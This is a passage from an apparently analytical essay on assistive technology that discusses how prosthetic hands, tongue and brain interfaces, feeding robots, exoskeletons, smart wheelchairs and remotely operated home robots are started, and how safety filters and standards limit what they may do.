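The same gesture closes the hand if it is open and opens it if it is closed. The user has only one movement to learn, but an accidental flap of the elbow while she is carrying something will make her drop it.

Zaman and colleagues compared three modes. In autonomous mode, the network both grasped and released. In manual mode, the user triggered both with a gesture. In hybrid mode, the network grasped and the user triggered the release, but only after the software had checked that the grip was secure. The software looked at the last 30 readings from force sensors in the fingertips to see whether the force had risen quickly and then levelled off, as it does when fingers close on an object until it can't be squeezed any further. If it found this pattern, it paused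 the network and began to accept the user's gesture. After the release, the network took over again.

The check prevents her from releasing an object before the hand has a firm hold on it. It doesn't protect against a misread gesture later, because any gesture the software accepts opens the hand at once.

Fifteen people tested the gestures, fourteen of them able-bodied and one a 61-year-old man born with underdeveloped hands. They picked up a sponge ball, a box of screws and a full mustard bottle and put them back on the table, each time on command. A trial succeeded if the hand did what was expected at the first attempt. The elbow flap succeeded 95.4% of the time, the shrug 95.0% and the wrist shake 87.9%. Ten of the fifteen liked the elbow flap best, and many found the shrug tiring and unnatural. Twelve, including the man with the limb difference, then used the elbow flap to compare the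 modes.

| | Autonomous | Hybrid | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all trials | 85.9% | 93.3% | 95.3% |
| Success, grasps only | 93.3% | 91.1% | 94.9% |
| Success, releases only | 77.9% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Feeling of control (out of 5) | 2.25 | 3.25 | 4.17 |
| Reliability (out of 5) | 2.58 | 3.58 | 4.17 |
| Ease of use (out of 5) | 3.33 | 4.00 | 3.42 |
| Votes for preferred mode (out of 12) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |

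Almost all of the benefit came from the release. The three modes did not differ significantly in grasping, but the hand failed to release correctly in 22% of trials when the network controlled the release and in about 4% when the user did. The participants were putting objects back on a table, where a network that detects surfaces should work best. Zaman and colleagues did not test handing over an object in mid-air, the case that motivated the design, where the gap might be wider.

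Manual mode gave people the strongest feeling of control and the highest success rate, but it got the fewest votes. (The half votes come from people who couldn't choose between two modes.) Zaman and colleagues suggest that people prefer less work to more precision, which fits the lower effort ratings for hybrid mode. They also mention that several participants were fascinated by a hand that moved by itself, and that autonomous mode was faster. A grasp and release took roughly 2 to 3 seconds, compared with 5 to 6 in manual mode, though they didn't measure these times formally. With twelve people and a difference of one and a half votes, the study can't show which of these explanations, if any, is right.

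The man with the limb difference was the only participant who resembled an intended user, and his answers differed from the group's. His favourite trigger was a small rotation of the forearm, a fourth gesture that only he tried. He was most comfortable with manual mode because it was predictable, but said he would choose autonomous mode for daily life if it became more reliable. He also informally tried an override mode, in which a gesture at any moment reverses whatever the hand is doing, and preferred it to the other three modes. His preference makes override mode worth testing properly, but so far it is one person's impression.

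The experiment provides plenty of evidence about misses and effort, but very little about false starts. Participants gave gestures on request while standing at a table. They ranked how much they worried about setting off the hand by accident, but nobody wore it during everyday activities such as running for a bus or beating eggs. The sensor supplies ten readings a second and the software checks each updated window, so a full day's wear would involve about as many decisions as the worked example above.

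### Triggers for the tongue

A person with a high spinal injury may be unable to move an elbow but can often still move the tongue. Nandi (2026), in *Tongue-Controlled Hand Exoskeleton Achieves 96% Grasping Success*, describes a study in the journal *npj Robotics* with five people whose arms were partly or completely paralysed. Each wore a dental retainer fitted to the roof of the mouth and selected commands by using the tongue to move a small titanium ball across a grid of 15 sensors in the retainer. A soft glove then closed the fingers by pulling on tendons, and electrical stimulation of the forearm could open them again.

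The researchers capped each stimulation at two seconds to prevent muscle fatigue. The cap also limits what one start can do, since a mistaken command to open the hand ends by itself. The 96% in the headline refers to successful grasps, not to how often the tongue sets off the glove by accident. People also use their tongues to talk and eat, so a meal would be a good test of how often that happens.

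Andreasen Struijk, Egsgaard and colleagues (2017) showed in *Wireless intraoral tongue control of an assistive robotic arm* that a person with tetraplegia could use a tongue interface to control all 14 movements of a robot arm. With that many positions available, a designer can put "start" and "confirm" far apart, so that a single accidental tongue movement is unlikely to trigger both. The two signals still depend on the same tongue and retainer, so they are not fully independent.

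### Brain signals and "no command"

Unlike a button, which gives no signal until someone presses it, the brain is always active. *Classifying motion states from neural activity of non-human primates for brain-computer interfaces* describes how a decoder that always turns brain activity into movement will move a cursor erratically while its user is resting. One remedy is to put a classifier in front of the decoder that only has to distinguish rest from intended movement. This classifier is in effect the trigger. Using it takes little effort because the user doesn't have to perform a separate action, but she may not notice when it fires.

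Researchers usually test these classifiers over short periods. In *Real-world evaluation of deep learning decoders for motor imagery EEG-based BCIs*, an operator asked each person to imagine 15 movements to the left and 15 to the right. The operator recorded a miss if the software recognised nothing within 10 seconds, and a false alarm if an arrow appeared on screen while the person was idle. The scoring is sensible, but such a short test leaves little idle time in which a false alarm could occur.

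False positive percentages are also hard to interpret without knowing how often the software makes a decision. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces* gives a false positive rate of 1.25% for the arm that Zhou and colleagues built. Over a 16-hour day, that rate would mean 7,200 false starts if the software made ten decisions a second, but only 12 if it made one a minute. The review calls for studies of how such errors add up over hours and days. False starts per hour of ordinary idle time, which Leinders and colleagues reported, would be more useful to someone deciding whether to use the machine every day.

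### A password for inner speech

If a brain interface that produces speech starts by mistake, it can voice a private thought. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* argues that mental privacy should include protection against such involuntary disclosure. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* discusses a proposal by Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong to judge a device's risk by the brain signals it reads. In their view, signals that accompany a deliberate attempt to speak carry a modest risk, while signals of meaning carry a much greater one because they are active whether or not the person wants to communicate.

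The boundary between attempted and imagined speech is not clean. In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025) recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people who had lost clear speech or could not speak at all. Words that the participants only imagined saying produced patterns similar to those of attempted speech, but weaker. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could recognise imagined sentences better than chance. When two participants silently counted shapes on a screen, a decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as they counted. Decoding more open-ended thinking gave mostly gibberish, so the system was far from being able to read thoughts in general.

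Kunz and colleagues also found a difference in the signal between attempted and imagined speech, which they call the motor-intent dimension. The difference was present even in a man who could move only his eyes. They used it to train a decoder on both kinds of speech, labelling the imagined sentences as silence. This largely stopped the decoder from producing words during inner speech, though they tested it only on recorded data.

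That method suits people who use attempted speech. For those who prefer inner speech, the team tried a password. The decoder suppressed all output until it detected the imagined keyword "chittychittybangbang". The team chose this keyword because it is phonetically complex and people rarely have reason to say it. The spoken wake word in the Chicago muscle-stimulation system serves a similar purpose.

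One participant tested the keyword in real time. She imagined 40 sentences twice, once with the keyword in front and once without, and the system responded correctly in 79 of the 80 trials (98.75%). The 95% confidence interval runs from 93.23% to 99.97%, so the true error rate could be almost 7%. The overall figure combines missed keywords and unwanted unlockings, so the single error could have been either.

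Half of the sentences in the test began with the keyword, and the team configured the language model for that proportion. In daily life, nearly all of a person's inner speech would not begin with it. If she silently produced 2,000 phrases a day without the keyword and 1% of them unlocked the system, it would say aloud 20 things she had meant to keep to herself. The test is too small to show whether the real rate is close to 1%.

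The keyword isn't an independent check, because the same decoder reads both the keyword and the sentences that follow it from the same electrodes. That decoder got 43% of the words in those sentences wrong, even with a vocabulary of only 50 words. A long, unusual keyword partly compensates for this, since a garbled ordinary sentence is unlikely to resemble it.

In the test, each use of the keyword unlocked a single sentence. This limits the damage from a false unlocking, but the user has to think six extra syllables before each sentence. If one keyword unlocked a whole conversation, talking would be easier, but any stray thought during it could be spoken aloud. Attempted speech needs no keyword, but it takes more physical effort, and the three people who used the inner-speech decoder preferred inner speech for that reason.

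## Assistance the user did not explicitly start

A user who gives a trigger, such as flapping an elbow or thinking of a nonsense word, wants the machine to act. Some machines start helping without a trigger, and some of their users prefer that.

The argument for always requiring an explicit command has four premises: the user knows best what she wants, she can signal it, she has time to signal it, and she finds the effort acceptable. If all four are true, waiting for her command has little downside and protects her from the kind of help that strangers forced on Berg and Parker.

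Each premise can fail in ordinary life. When one does, there is less reason to wait for the user to start the machine, but we still have to decide who or what should start it instead. For example, a woman who has no time to call for help has not agreed to whatever the manufacturer thinks she needs.

### A feeding robot that responds to chewing and talking

The effort of signalling is hardest to justify at mealtimes. Many feeding robots need the user to signal for every bite, for example by pressing a button or opening their mouth, which can interrupt a conversation.

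*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani et al., 2025) describes a feeding system with a robot arm that times each bite from what the user is doing anyway. The user wears a throat microphone, which picks up the vibrations of chewing, swallowing and speech, and glasses with a motion sensor. A small neural network uses the last second of data to estimate the time until the next bite. If the estimate is at or below a threshold, the arm moves towards the user's mouth; otherwise, it stops where it is. The user can set the threshold on a five-point scale from cautious to assertive, with a middle setting of six seconds.

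For people it had not been trained on, the network's estimates were wrong by 2.83 seconds on average, only slightly better than the 3.25 seconds for always guessing the mean. At the middle setting, its decisions agreed 67% of the time with those of six people who had moved the arm themselves by holding down a button. An arm that always moved would have agreed 40% of the time, so one that never moved would have agreed about 60% of the time. Padmanabha and colleagues point out that many different timings can suit the same person, so a mismatch isn't necessarily a mistake. The system also keeps updating its decision, so it can soon stop an arm that has started too early.

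Fifteen people without motor impairments tried the wearable-sensor system while strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. They compared it with a robot that brought food every 45 seconds and one that waited for them to turn to a camera and open their mouths. When they ate alone, all fifteen found the timing appropriate with the sensors and with the mouth signal, but only eight did with the fixed interval. During conversation, thirteen found the timing appropriate with the sensors, thirteen with the fixed interval and eleven with the mouth signal. Participants felt about as much in control with the sensors as with the mouth signal, with less physical effort, and thirteen ranked the sensors first overall.

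However, the comparison changed two things at once. The sensor system needed no deliberate signal and could pause on the way to the mouth, whereas the other robot waited for an open mouth and then completed its whole movement. A robot that started on an open mouth and paused when the user talked might have done just as well. The study is therefore better evidence for pausing than for removing the explicit start.

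Two people with motor impairments then used the system at home, with a different robot arm. A man with a spinal cord injury chose the most cautious setting, and a woman with multiple sclerosis chose the most assertive. Both gave the system the top score for feeling in control when they ate alone. The woman said it was "way better" than her caregivers, some of whom bring the fork while she is still chewing or talking to someone.

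### When implicit cues are suitable

Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026), in *Control Without Control*, use the term implicit control for this arrangement, in which the robot acts by itself but adjusts to the user's natural behaviour. They analysed participants' comments on WAFFLE and on CRAFTT, a feeding system from Imperial College London. CRAFTT estimates the user's comfort from video of her face, head movements and gaze, and adjusts how fast the arm approaches and how far from her mouth it stops. Twenty-six people without impairments had compared it with a version that did not adapt. Some of the researchers had worked on the original systems, and only one person coded each set of comments.

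The comments had two main themes, workload and sense of control. All 11 comments on workload described the adaptive systems as less work. On control, 11 of the 15 comments about WAFFLE and 13 of the 15 about CRAFTT linked the feeling of control to a robot that responded to the person. In other comments, people praised WAFFLE for fitting into a conversation or CRAFTT for adapting to personal preferences. One person liked CRAFTT because it was faster and another because it was slower. These figures count comments on each theme, not participants, so they don't show how common each view was.

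Some people preferred to signal the robot by opening their mouths because that signal was clear. One said that delaying the sensor-controlled robot meant "coming up with something" to influence it. Others felt they had to stay "unnaturally still", and one had to stay alert because the system sometimes failed to detect that the person was still chewing. Implicit control saves the user from giving deliberate signals, but she may have to watch what she does because the system treats her ordinary behaviour as signals. For example, it can offer her a piece of melon when she has only paused to think of a word.

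Users can also feel more in control than they are. One CRAFTT participant said, "I really felt I could stop it with my reactions", but the system Gupta and colleagues describe adjusts only speed and distance.

Their guidelines recommend implicit control for tasks that are tiring to direct or where comfort matters a lot, provided that the user's natural signals affect the robot's actions predictably. Implicit control is unsuitable when the sensors can't read those signals reliably or the user can't anticipate their effect. They add that designers can combine it with explicit controls, such as a safety override.

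They also suggest that people who would otherwise depend on a caregiver may still feel in control of a somewhat unreliable robot. That is plausible, but their data included only two such people, and a lack of good alternatives is a poor reason to accept errors.

An explicit override seems essential here, because chewing and talking are awkward ways to refuse food. In the home trials, the arm also ignored these cues in the last five centimetres before the user's mouth, so it would keep moving even if she started talking. Padmanabha and colleagues reasonably added this rule because earlier participants had accidentally stopped the robot by opening their mouths in anticipation.

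The user could still start the meal itself with a command, choose how assertive the robot should be, and let her chewing set the pace.

### Falls and collisions

Someone who slips has no time to ask for help. *Efficacy of stumble recovery assistance in a knee exoskeleton* explains that to recover from a stumble, a person must take a large enough step soon enough to regain control of the trunk. Even a click made through a brain implant can take more than a second to register. A powered exoskeleton can respond to a sudden loss of balance, whereas canes and walkers can't, as *A Personalized Dynamic Balance Evaluation Paradigm for Hip Exoskeleton-Assisted Walking* (2026) points out.

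Monaco et al. (2017), in *An ecologically-controlled exoskeleton can improve balance recovery after slippage*, describe a hip exoskeleton that starts assisting without a command. As the wearer walks, the software tracks the rhythm of the hips and predicts their angles. If the measured angles differ too much from the prediction, the motors apply a counteracting torque, or turning force, at the hips. The researchers tested it by making people slip unexpectedly during steady walking.

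Help that starts quickly can still be unsafe. *Systematic Evaluation of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Parameters for Enhancing Gait Stability* (2026) reports that stability during a slip depends on both the strength of the torque and how it is spread over time. The best timing and strength also vary widely between people. *Design and Testing of a Wearable Lower-Limb Exoskeleton for Investigating Falls Prevention* warns that catching a fall after it has begun may require forces and speeds too high to be safe.

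Automatic braking at low speed mainly helps people who haven't noticed the obstacle, but at higher speed even an alert driver may need it. In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment* (Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues, 2016), the wheelchair moved at 0.3 metres per second and began to slow 0.6 metres from an obstacle. That left two seconds before impact, enough for many drivers to stop if they had seen the obstacle. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, a wheelchair would cover the same distance in 0.4 seconds.

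### Permission given in advance

A user can give a machine standing permission to start a particular action by itself whenever it detects a named hazard. For example, she might allow her wheelchair to brake whenever it is about to roll off a kerb. According to the trade publication Mobility Management, LUCI, a commercial add-on for powered wheelchairs, protects against both collisions and such drop-offs.

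It is debatable whether a start under standing permission is still the user's activation. A bank customer who sets up a regular payment authorises every instalment of a fixed sum on a fixed date, even if she later forgets about it. An assistive machine, however, has to infer whether the hazard is present. The exoskeleton that Monaco et al. tested responds to a mismatch in hip angles, which is only a sign of a slip. Suddenly running for a bus would also break the walking rhythm and might set off the motors. The wearer agreed to help with falls, and it would be a stretch to say that she also agreed to be pushed while running.

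Standing permission should count as activation by the user if she chose to give it, knows what triggers the system and what it will then do, and can withdraw it at any time. If the manufacturer turns the function on by default and she never changes the setting, she has only failed to object. Even a well-informed user can't withdraw her permission during a fall, so she depends on decisions that she and the designers made earlier.

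Those decisions are harder to make when software has learned the response. *Learning Ankle Exoskeleton Control for Reactive Standing Balance Through Neuromusculoskeletal Simulation* (2026) describes a controller trained on simulated bodies to help with balance. It recommends simulating more varied people so that the assistance suits different body sizes and ways of recovering balance. A wearer can't know much about what she is permitting until someone has tested such a controller on people like her.

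It also matters whether the machine blocks a movement or makes one. A user could reasonably let a wheelchair brake on its own but refuse to let an exoskeleton move her legs. Braking also has risks, since a chair that wrongly detects an obstacle could stop in the middle of a road.

### Drivers with cognitive impairment

The premises that users know best and can signal what they want seem weakest for people with dementia. How, Wang and Mihailidis (2013) explain in *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* that people with dementia may be denied a powered wheelchair because of safety concerns. Insisting on full manual control may then leave them without one. The researchers' add-on stops the chair before a collision and plays audio prompts that help the driver find a way around the obstacle.

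Viswanathan and colleagues tested three kinds of help with driving a powered wheelchair with ten residents of care homes in British Columbia. The residents were 62 to 98 years old and had mild to moderate cognitive impairment. Five had already been refused a powered wheelchair. In the stopping mode, the chair slowed down and stopped near obstacles. In the steering mode, it turned away from them and gave spoken directions when the driver was off route. In the automatic mode, it drove itself, and the resident could stop it by pulling back on the joystick or telling the researcher. A researcher simulated the software using a second joystick.

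Each resident completed 45 trials over five tasks, including using a lift and parking under a table. They ranked the three modes after each task, for a total of 50 rankings.

| Comparison | Preferred the first | Preferred the second | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering or stopping | 28 | 9 | 13 |
| Steering or automatic | 26 | 17 | 7 |
| Automatic or stopping | 26 | 18 | 6 |

The preference for steering over each of the other modes was statistically significant, but the 50 rankings came from only ten people, which makes them weaker evidence than if each had come from a different person. Residents disliked losing momentum when the chair stopped. All of them said at some point that they would rather drive the chair themselves than have it drive them.

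No mode offered advice alone, so the study can't show whether spoken directions would have been enough. One man objected to the directions, saying "but I do not want to go back that way". A woman got tired of the voice and wanted the system to act without explanation. Another participant suggested that people with poor memory might need constant reminders of what the chair was doing.

That participant, a woman who was often confused and disoriented, said that her judgement wasn't always good, and she welcomed the braking. But she also wanted the chair to go where she chose, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it didn't hurt anyone. These wishes are compatible, because a person can know where she wants to go without noticing a table leg in her way. Her poor awareness of obstacles is a reason for the chair to help her avoid them, but not for it to choose her destination.

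The study only partly supports this distinction, because the researchers set the destination in every trial. A resident who sets out for a house she sold years ago is a harder case. Avoiding obstacles won't help her, and if the machine follows her command, it will take her somewhere she may no longer be able to go.

Users' needs can also change from day to day. A man with Parkinson's disease wanted the automatic mode when his symptoms made movement difficult, but wanted to drive himself at other times. A single assessment of his abilities would give him too much or too little help on some days.

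People who can't signal precisely may still be able to give a simpler command. Viswanathan and colleagues propose a hold-to-run mode in which the wheelchair controls its own speed and direction while the user pushes the joystick, and stops when she releases it. They haven't tested it, but it would help people who struggle to steer and still let them decide when the chair starts and stops.

Some people can't give informed permission even with this kind of help. The study accepted written consent from a substitute decision maker, someone authorised to decide on the resident's behalf. If a daughter agrees to automatic braking for her father, the braking may well be justified, but the permission is hers. Saying that he activated it would hide who made the decision and who can reverse it.

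His objections should still count. When the chair drove itself up to a table, some residents waved their hands, shouted "stop!" or reached out and tapped the table. A real system that recognised only a pull on the joystick would miss all of these. Accepting them would cause some unnecessary stops, since the chair was moving very slowly and would have stopped in time. But an unnecessary stop takes only a few seconds, and taking a frightened person seriously seems worth the delay. Implicit cues may therefore be more useful for stopping a machine than for starting it.

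### Starts by caregivers and therapists

Robert Riener, who builds wearable robots at ETH Zurich, told the Hindustan Times that a caretaker can switch on some autonomous devices for people who can't move their limbs. He said brain-computer interfaces, which someone completely paralysed might use instead, were neither easy to apply nor reliable. For such a user, it may work far better if a caregiver starts the device.

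Caregivers may also want things that the user doesn't. In *Discussion of Intelligent Electric Wheelchairs for Caregivers and Care Recipients* (2019), one participant wanted the chair to make an emergency stop if a person with paralysis might fall. Another liked the idea of chairs moving together, because they could bring everyone in a care home to the dining room at almost the same time. The emergency stop clearly benefits the person in the chair, but the group trip also suits the home's timetable, and a resident who isn't hungry should be able to stay where she is.

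Being able to refuse assistance is much less useful if the user can only do so through the person who started the machine. The woman with multiple sclerosis already has to tell distracted caregivers to wait until she has finished chewing. If one of them starts a feeding robot and then turns to the television, she needs to be able to stop it herself.

Information about the user can also go to other people. Mobility Management reports that LUCI can connect the user with family and caregivers through online alerts. An alert that her chair might tip could bring help quickly. It could also persuade her family that she shouldn't have the chair, so she has good reason to want a say in who receives the alerts.

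Therapists can have even more direct control. The Brighter Side of News' *New exoskeleton teaches stroke patients to walk with therapist guidance* describes a system in which a therapist and a patient each wear a leg exoskeleton. Software links their hips and knees as if by springs, so the therapist's steps guide the patient's and the therapist feels how the patient responds. Eight stroke patients tried it on a treadmill. They took longer and higher steps than in standard therapy, and in some phases of walking they supplied more than half of the force themselves.

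The link lets the patient object without speaking, because the therapist can feel her legs resist. But stiffness or fatigue might also cause resistance, so the therapist has to interpret it. The researchers hope to extend this kind of therapy to the home with remote support. A remote therapist may find it harder to tell reluctance from stiffness, so a separate way for the patient to stop the therapy would matter more.

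### Remote operators in the home

In October 2025, 1X launched NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, acknowledged that remote operators would do much of the work at first (DroneXL, 2025). NEO is a general household product, but it raises the same question of who may start a machine near someone else's body.

1X's website, as quoted by The NESS (2025), a blog, describes the NEO robot as autonomous by default. If it doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a 1X employee to guide it. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* adds that the owner can list tasks for these sessions and that the operator controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, owners can also bar the robot from areas of the home while it is under remote control, and 1X promises to blur the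 faces of people who don't want to appear on video.

When the owner approves a time window, they give the operator a kind of standing permission, tied to a person instead of a hazard. It is much broader than permission to brake at a kerb, because the operator can choose many different movements within the window. The task list and the forbidden areas narrow it, but the owner still doesn't approve each movement.

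The owner gives the approval but may not be the person the robot is helping. A son could buy the robot for his mother and schedule operators from another city. The Robot Report suggests placing remotely operated humanoids in facilities for older people, which would probably own them. In either case, the person being helped might never have given approval.

The Robot Report also argues that 1X needs to be open about when someone is controlling the robot remotely. Telling people once may not be enough. Viswanathan and colleagues told participants before every driving session that a researcher could control the wheelchair, yet several spoke as if the chair were acting by itself. A resident with a poor memory would need a clear sign on the robot the whole time an operator is connected.

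She would also need to be able to end the session herself. An app on her son's phone doesn't let her do that, but a large stop button on the robot might, if she can reach it. If she can't, the operator has to treat a shout or a raised hand as a refusal, even when the owner has approved the session.

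## Limits on what the system may do

An assistive system's actions affect the user no matter who starts it. The owner of a NEO robot can bar it from parts of the home, such as the bathroom, while a remote operator controls it. But this doesn't limit how fast the robot may move elsewhere or how hard it may grip somebody's arm.

We can define the permitted action scope as a set P(x, k, t), which contains every command the system may carry out when the state is x, the task is k and the time is t. The state includes where the arm is, what it is holding and how far it is from the user's face. Moving the gripper towards the user at 10 cm per second might be in the set while it holds a spoon during lunch. The same movement should not be in the set if the gripper is holding a knife, if the task changes to clearing the table, or if the half hour of feeding she authorised is over.

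The state can include only what the system measures or what someone has entered. If nothing measures the temperature of the soup, the designer can't write a working rule against serving it too hot.

### Lists, boundaries and filters

The simplest way to enforce a scope is a list of allowed actions. The arm can scoop food, bring a cup or put a cup down, and it has no command for anything else. The Chicago muscle-stimulation system has a list like this. A short list is easy to test, but it controls which actions the arm performs much better than how it performs them. "Bring the cup" may still take the arm past her eyes. A list can also rule out uses nobody foresaw. The people in Short's lab who watered their plants with a cup-carrying robot couldn't have done so if its only command had been "bring the cup to my mouth".

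Limits on space, force and speed apply to any action, including those the designers didn't anticipate. A cap of 25 cm per second applies whether the arm is carrying a drink or watering a plant. The weakness of such a cap is that it is the same for a cup of bleach as for a cup of water.

A safety filter checks each command just before the motors receive it. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) describes a filter that takes a command aimed purely at the task, u_task, and returns the closest command u in P, the set of commands that satisfy the safety constraints. A command that is already permitted passes through unchanged.

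A single robotic arm can use all of these limits. A list might let it bring a glass, a fixed boundary might keep it away from the wheelchair's control panel, and a filter might slow it down near the user's face.

The filter also changes her commands when she steers with a joystick, so the arm may slow down or swerve for no reason she can see. Farhadi and colleagues warn that systems that often override users without a clear justification frustrate them and erode their trust. If a light or tone came on whenever the filter changed a command, she would at least know that the joystick wasn't broken.

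### From virtual fixtures to task templates

Engineers set limits for particular tasks long before robots used language models. In 1993, Rosenberg published a paper on "virtual fixtures", which *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) describes as computer-generated overlays that constrain or guide a person operating a robot remotely. They guide the operator much as a ruler guides someone drawing a line.

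A guidance fixture favours some directions over others. In a simple version, the software splits the user's push into a part along the preferred path, F_along, and a part across it, F_across. The robot moves in proportion to F_along + λF_across, where λ is between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 there is no guidance, and at λ = 0 the robot can only move along the path. Suppose a user with a tremor pushes with 10 newtons at 30 degrees to the line to her mouth. About 8.7 newtons act along the line and 5 across it. With λ = 0.2, the sideways part counts as 1 newton, so the spoon moves less than 7 degrees off the line.

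A forbidden-region fixture only stops the robot from crossing a boundary, so a user with such a region around her eyes can still move the arm anywhere else. A guidance fixture affects every movement because it favours a path that somebody chose in advance. It helps a great deal when she wants to follow that path but gets in her way when she doesn't.

Virtual fixtures are now the main way of enforcing shared control in surgical robots, according to *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework*. *SoftNash* (2025) addresses the conflict that can arise when a fixture pulls one way and the operator pulls the other. It models the two as players in a mathematical game and softens the solution so that the fixture doesn't work against the operator. *Learning Geometry-Aware Virtual Fixtures From Sparse Demonstrations* (2026) is about learning fixtures from a few examples, which could save an engineer from drawing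 each one by hand. On an assistive arm, a learned fixture may reproduce the habits of whoever gave the examples. If a caregiver always feeds from the right because her chair is there, the fixture may favour the right as well.

Shared control templates, which Quere and colleagues introduced in 2020, extend the idea to a whole task. *Understanding Shared Control for Assistive Robotic Arms* (2023) explains that a template divides a skill into phases, each with its own constraints and its own rule for turning the user's input into movement.

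For pouring a drink, a template might work like this:

- while the bottle is far from the glass, the joystick moves it around and the software keeps it upright;
- once the neck is over the rim, the same joystick tilts the bottle and the software holds the neck in place;
- when she tilts it back, the joystick moves the bottle again.

The user needs to control only one or two of the arm's seven values at a time, because the constraints fix the rest. This lets her pour for herself with a joystick, which would be very slow without the constraints. She still decides when to start pouring, how fast to pour and when to stop.

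Rajapakshe and Odobez (2025), in *Giving Sense to Inputs*, apply a similar idea to continuous movement. They encode a movement as a canal surface, which is a tube around a path, and link the joystick to directions that follow the tube. In a study with 20 participants, this reduced workload and improved usability. The comparison system encoded movement similarly, so the benefit probably came more from how the joystick was linked to the path than from the tube itself. Three wheelchair users then tried the system for everyday activities and painting. Painting is a good test of a task-specific limit because a tube that suits drinking would be far too narrow for someone who hasn't decided what to paint.

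A template only helps with tasks someone has written one for. An arm that works only through templates is in effect limited to a list of allowed actions, so it needs a slower manual mode for everything else.

### A speed limit that tightens near the face

Many safety filters use a control barrier function, a formula used to keep a system's state inside a chosen safe set. The simplest case has one dimension. Let d be the distance from the gripper to the user's face, m the minimum distance we want to keep, and v the gripper's approach speed. The room left is h = d − m, and the arm is safe as long as h isn't negative.

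If the face is still, h shrinks at the rate v. The barrier rule is that h may shrink no faster than a × h, where a is a number called the gain. This gives the speed limit:

v ≤ a(d − m)

An arm that always moves at exactly this limit has h(0)e^(−at) of room left after t seconds, which approaches zero but never reaches it. A slower arm has more room left. So an arm that starts outside the minimum distance stays outside it.

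With a = 2 per second and m = 5 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 40 cm per second from 25 cm away and 10 cm per second from 10 cm away. At 5 cm it may not approach at all. If the user moves the gripper closer with the joystick from 10 cm away, the filter leaves a command of 8 cm per second unchanged and reduces a command of 30 cm per second to 10. She can always pull the arm away as fast as the motors allow.

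Designers might overlook that the filter can also move the arm without a command. If she leans forward until her face is 4 cm from the gripper, the formula gives a limit of −2 cm per second, so the filter makes the arm back away. Most users would want that, but if the gripper holds a full glass, some of the water may spill on her.

The calculation assumes that her face is still and that the arm can change speed instantly. If she leans forward at 15 cm per second, the software has to subtract her speed from the limit, and at 10 cm the arm must retreat at 5 cm per second. A real arm also takes time to brake. When it moves at the speed limit, it must brake at a × v, which is 80 cm per second squared at 40 cm per second. A heavy arm that can't brake that hard needs a lower gain, which slows every movement near the user.

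### Feeding, and who may change the limits

A feeding robot has to enter the zone that this rule forbids. With m = 5 cm, the spoon stops 5 cm from the user's lips. Even if she can lean forward to reach it, the arm will back away as she does.

The limits therefore have to change with the task. Setting m to −3 cm would let the spoon travel 3 cm past her lips, and the same formula would let it cross them at up to 6 cm per second. That may suit a spoon entering an open mouth, but it would also let a spoon slightly to one side press 3 cm into her cheek. The arm also needs a force limit near the mouth, and the software should relax the distance rule only for a spoon and only while she is eating. The WAFFLE robot ignored chewing and talking in the last five centimetres, which makes the remaining limits there even more important.

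Industrial standards distinguish between speed and separation monitoring, where a robot keeps its distance from people, and power and force limiting, where it may touch them but must not injure them. A feeding arm has to switch between the two several dozen times per meal.

Somebody has to have the authority to make that change. In a factory, the employer decides who is authorised. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots. The new edition requires safety settings to be protected against unauthorised change, including with checksums that reveal whether someone has altered them. It also covers remote control over a network and when local control has priority.

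In a home, it isn't obvious who should set the limits on an assistive robot arm. The manufacturer knows how hard the arm can hit, the caregiver knows how the user's morning went, and the user knows how close she will let a spoon come. If the manufacturer locks every setting, she can't adjust a machine that touches her face, but if anyone can change them, a visiting relative could remove the limit on force.

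Anyone nearby should be able to stop or slow the arm temporarily, but lasting changes to its limits, whether tighter or looser, should require the user's agreement. A common suggestion might be to let anyone tighten a limit but only authorised people loosen it. That works in a moment of danger, but it would also let a caregiver decide what another adult may drink, by permanently shrinking the arm's reach so that it can't get to the wine. The manufacturer would set an outer limit that nobody in the house could exceed. Any extra permission for a meal should end automatically when the meal does.

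The outer limit becomes contentious when it filters the user's joystick commands as well as the machine's own decisions, because it may then be protecting her from herself rather than from the machine. Someone who can hold a knife is free to cut bread in a risky way. A person who uses a robotic arm to hold the knife could reasonably ask for the same freedom, at least where she is the only one at risk. The manufacturer will probably refuse, since it may have to answer for an injury.

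Software can also switch the limits when it detects that a meal has started. Like a trigger, this detection can misfire, which would bring the gripper closer to the user's face than she expects. It seems wise for the software to ask her before switching, once per meal.

### The force and speed limits in robot standards

The best-documented numerical limits come from ISO 10218, which ISO revised in February 2025, but they weren't written for assistive machines. *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the part of the standard on robot applications, covers workplaces where the public has little or no access and the people near the robot are working adults. It excludes "prosthetics and other aids for the physically impaired", along with healthcare and household products.

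The standard caps reduced speed at 250 mm (25 cm) per second. In the barrier example, this fixed cap would be the stricter limit at distances above 17.5 cm, and the barrier rule would be stricter at shorter distances.

The 2025 edition also creates a category for weak robots, called Class I. *New standards for industrial robots* (Ferraro, Freda and Pera, 2025) gives three conditions for it: the moving parts weigh at most 10 kg, the robot can't move faster than 250 mm per second, and it can't exert more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of 5 kg. All three conditions apply to what the machine can physically do without safety software. Fifty newtons is below the pain threshold of every body part that researchers at the University of Mainz tested.

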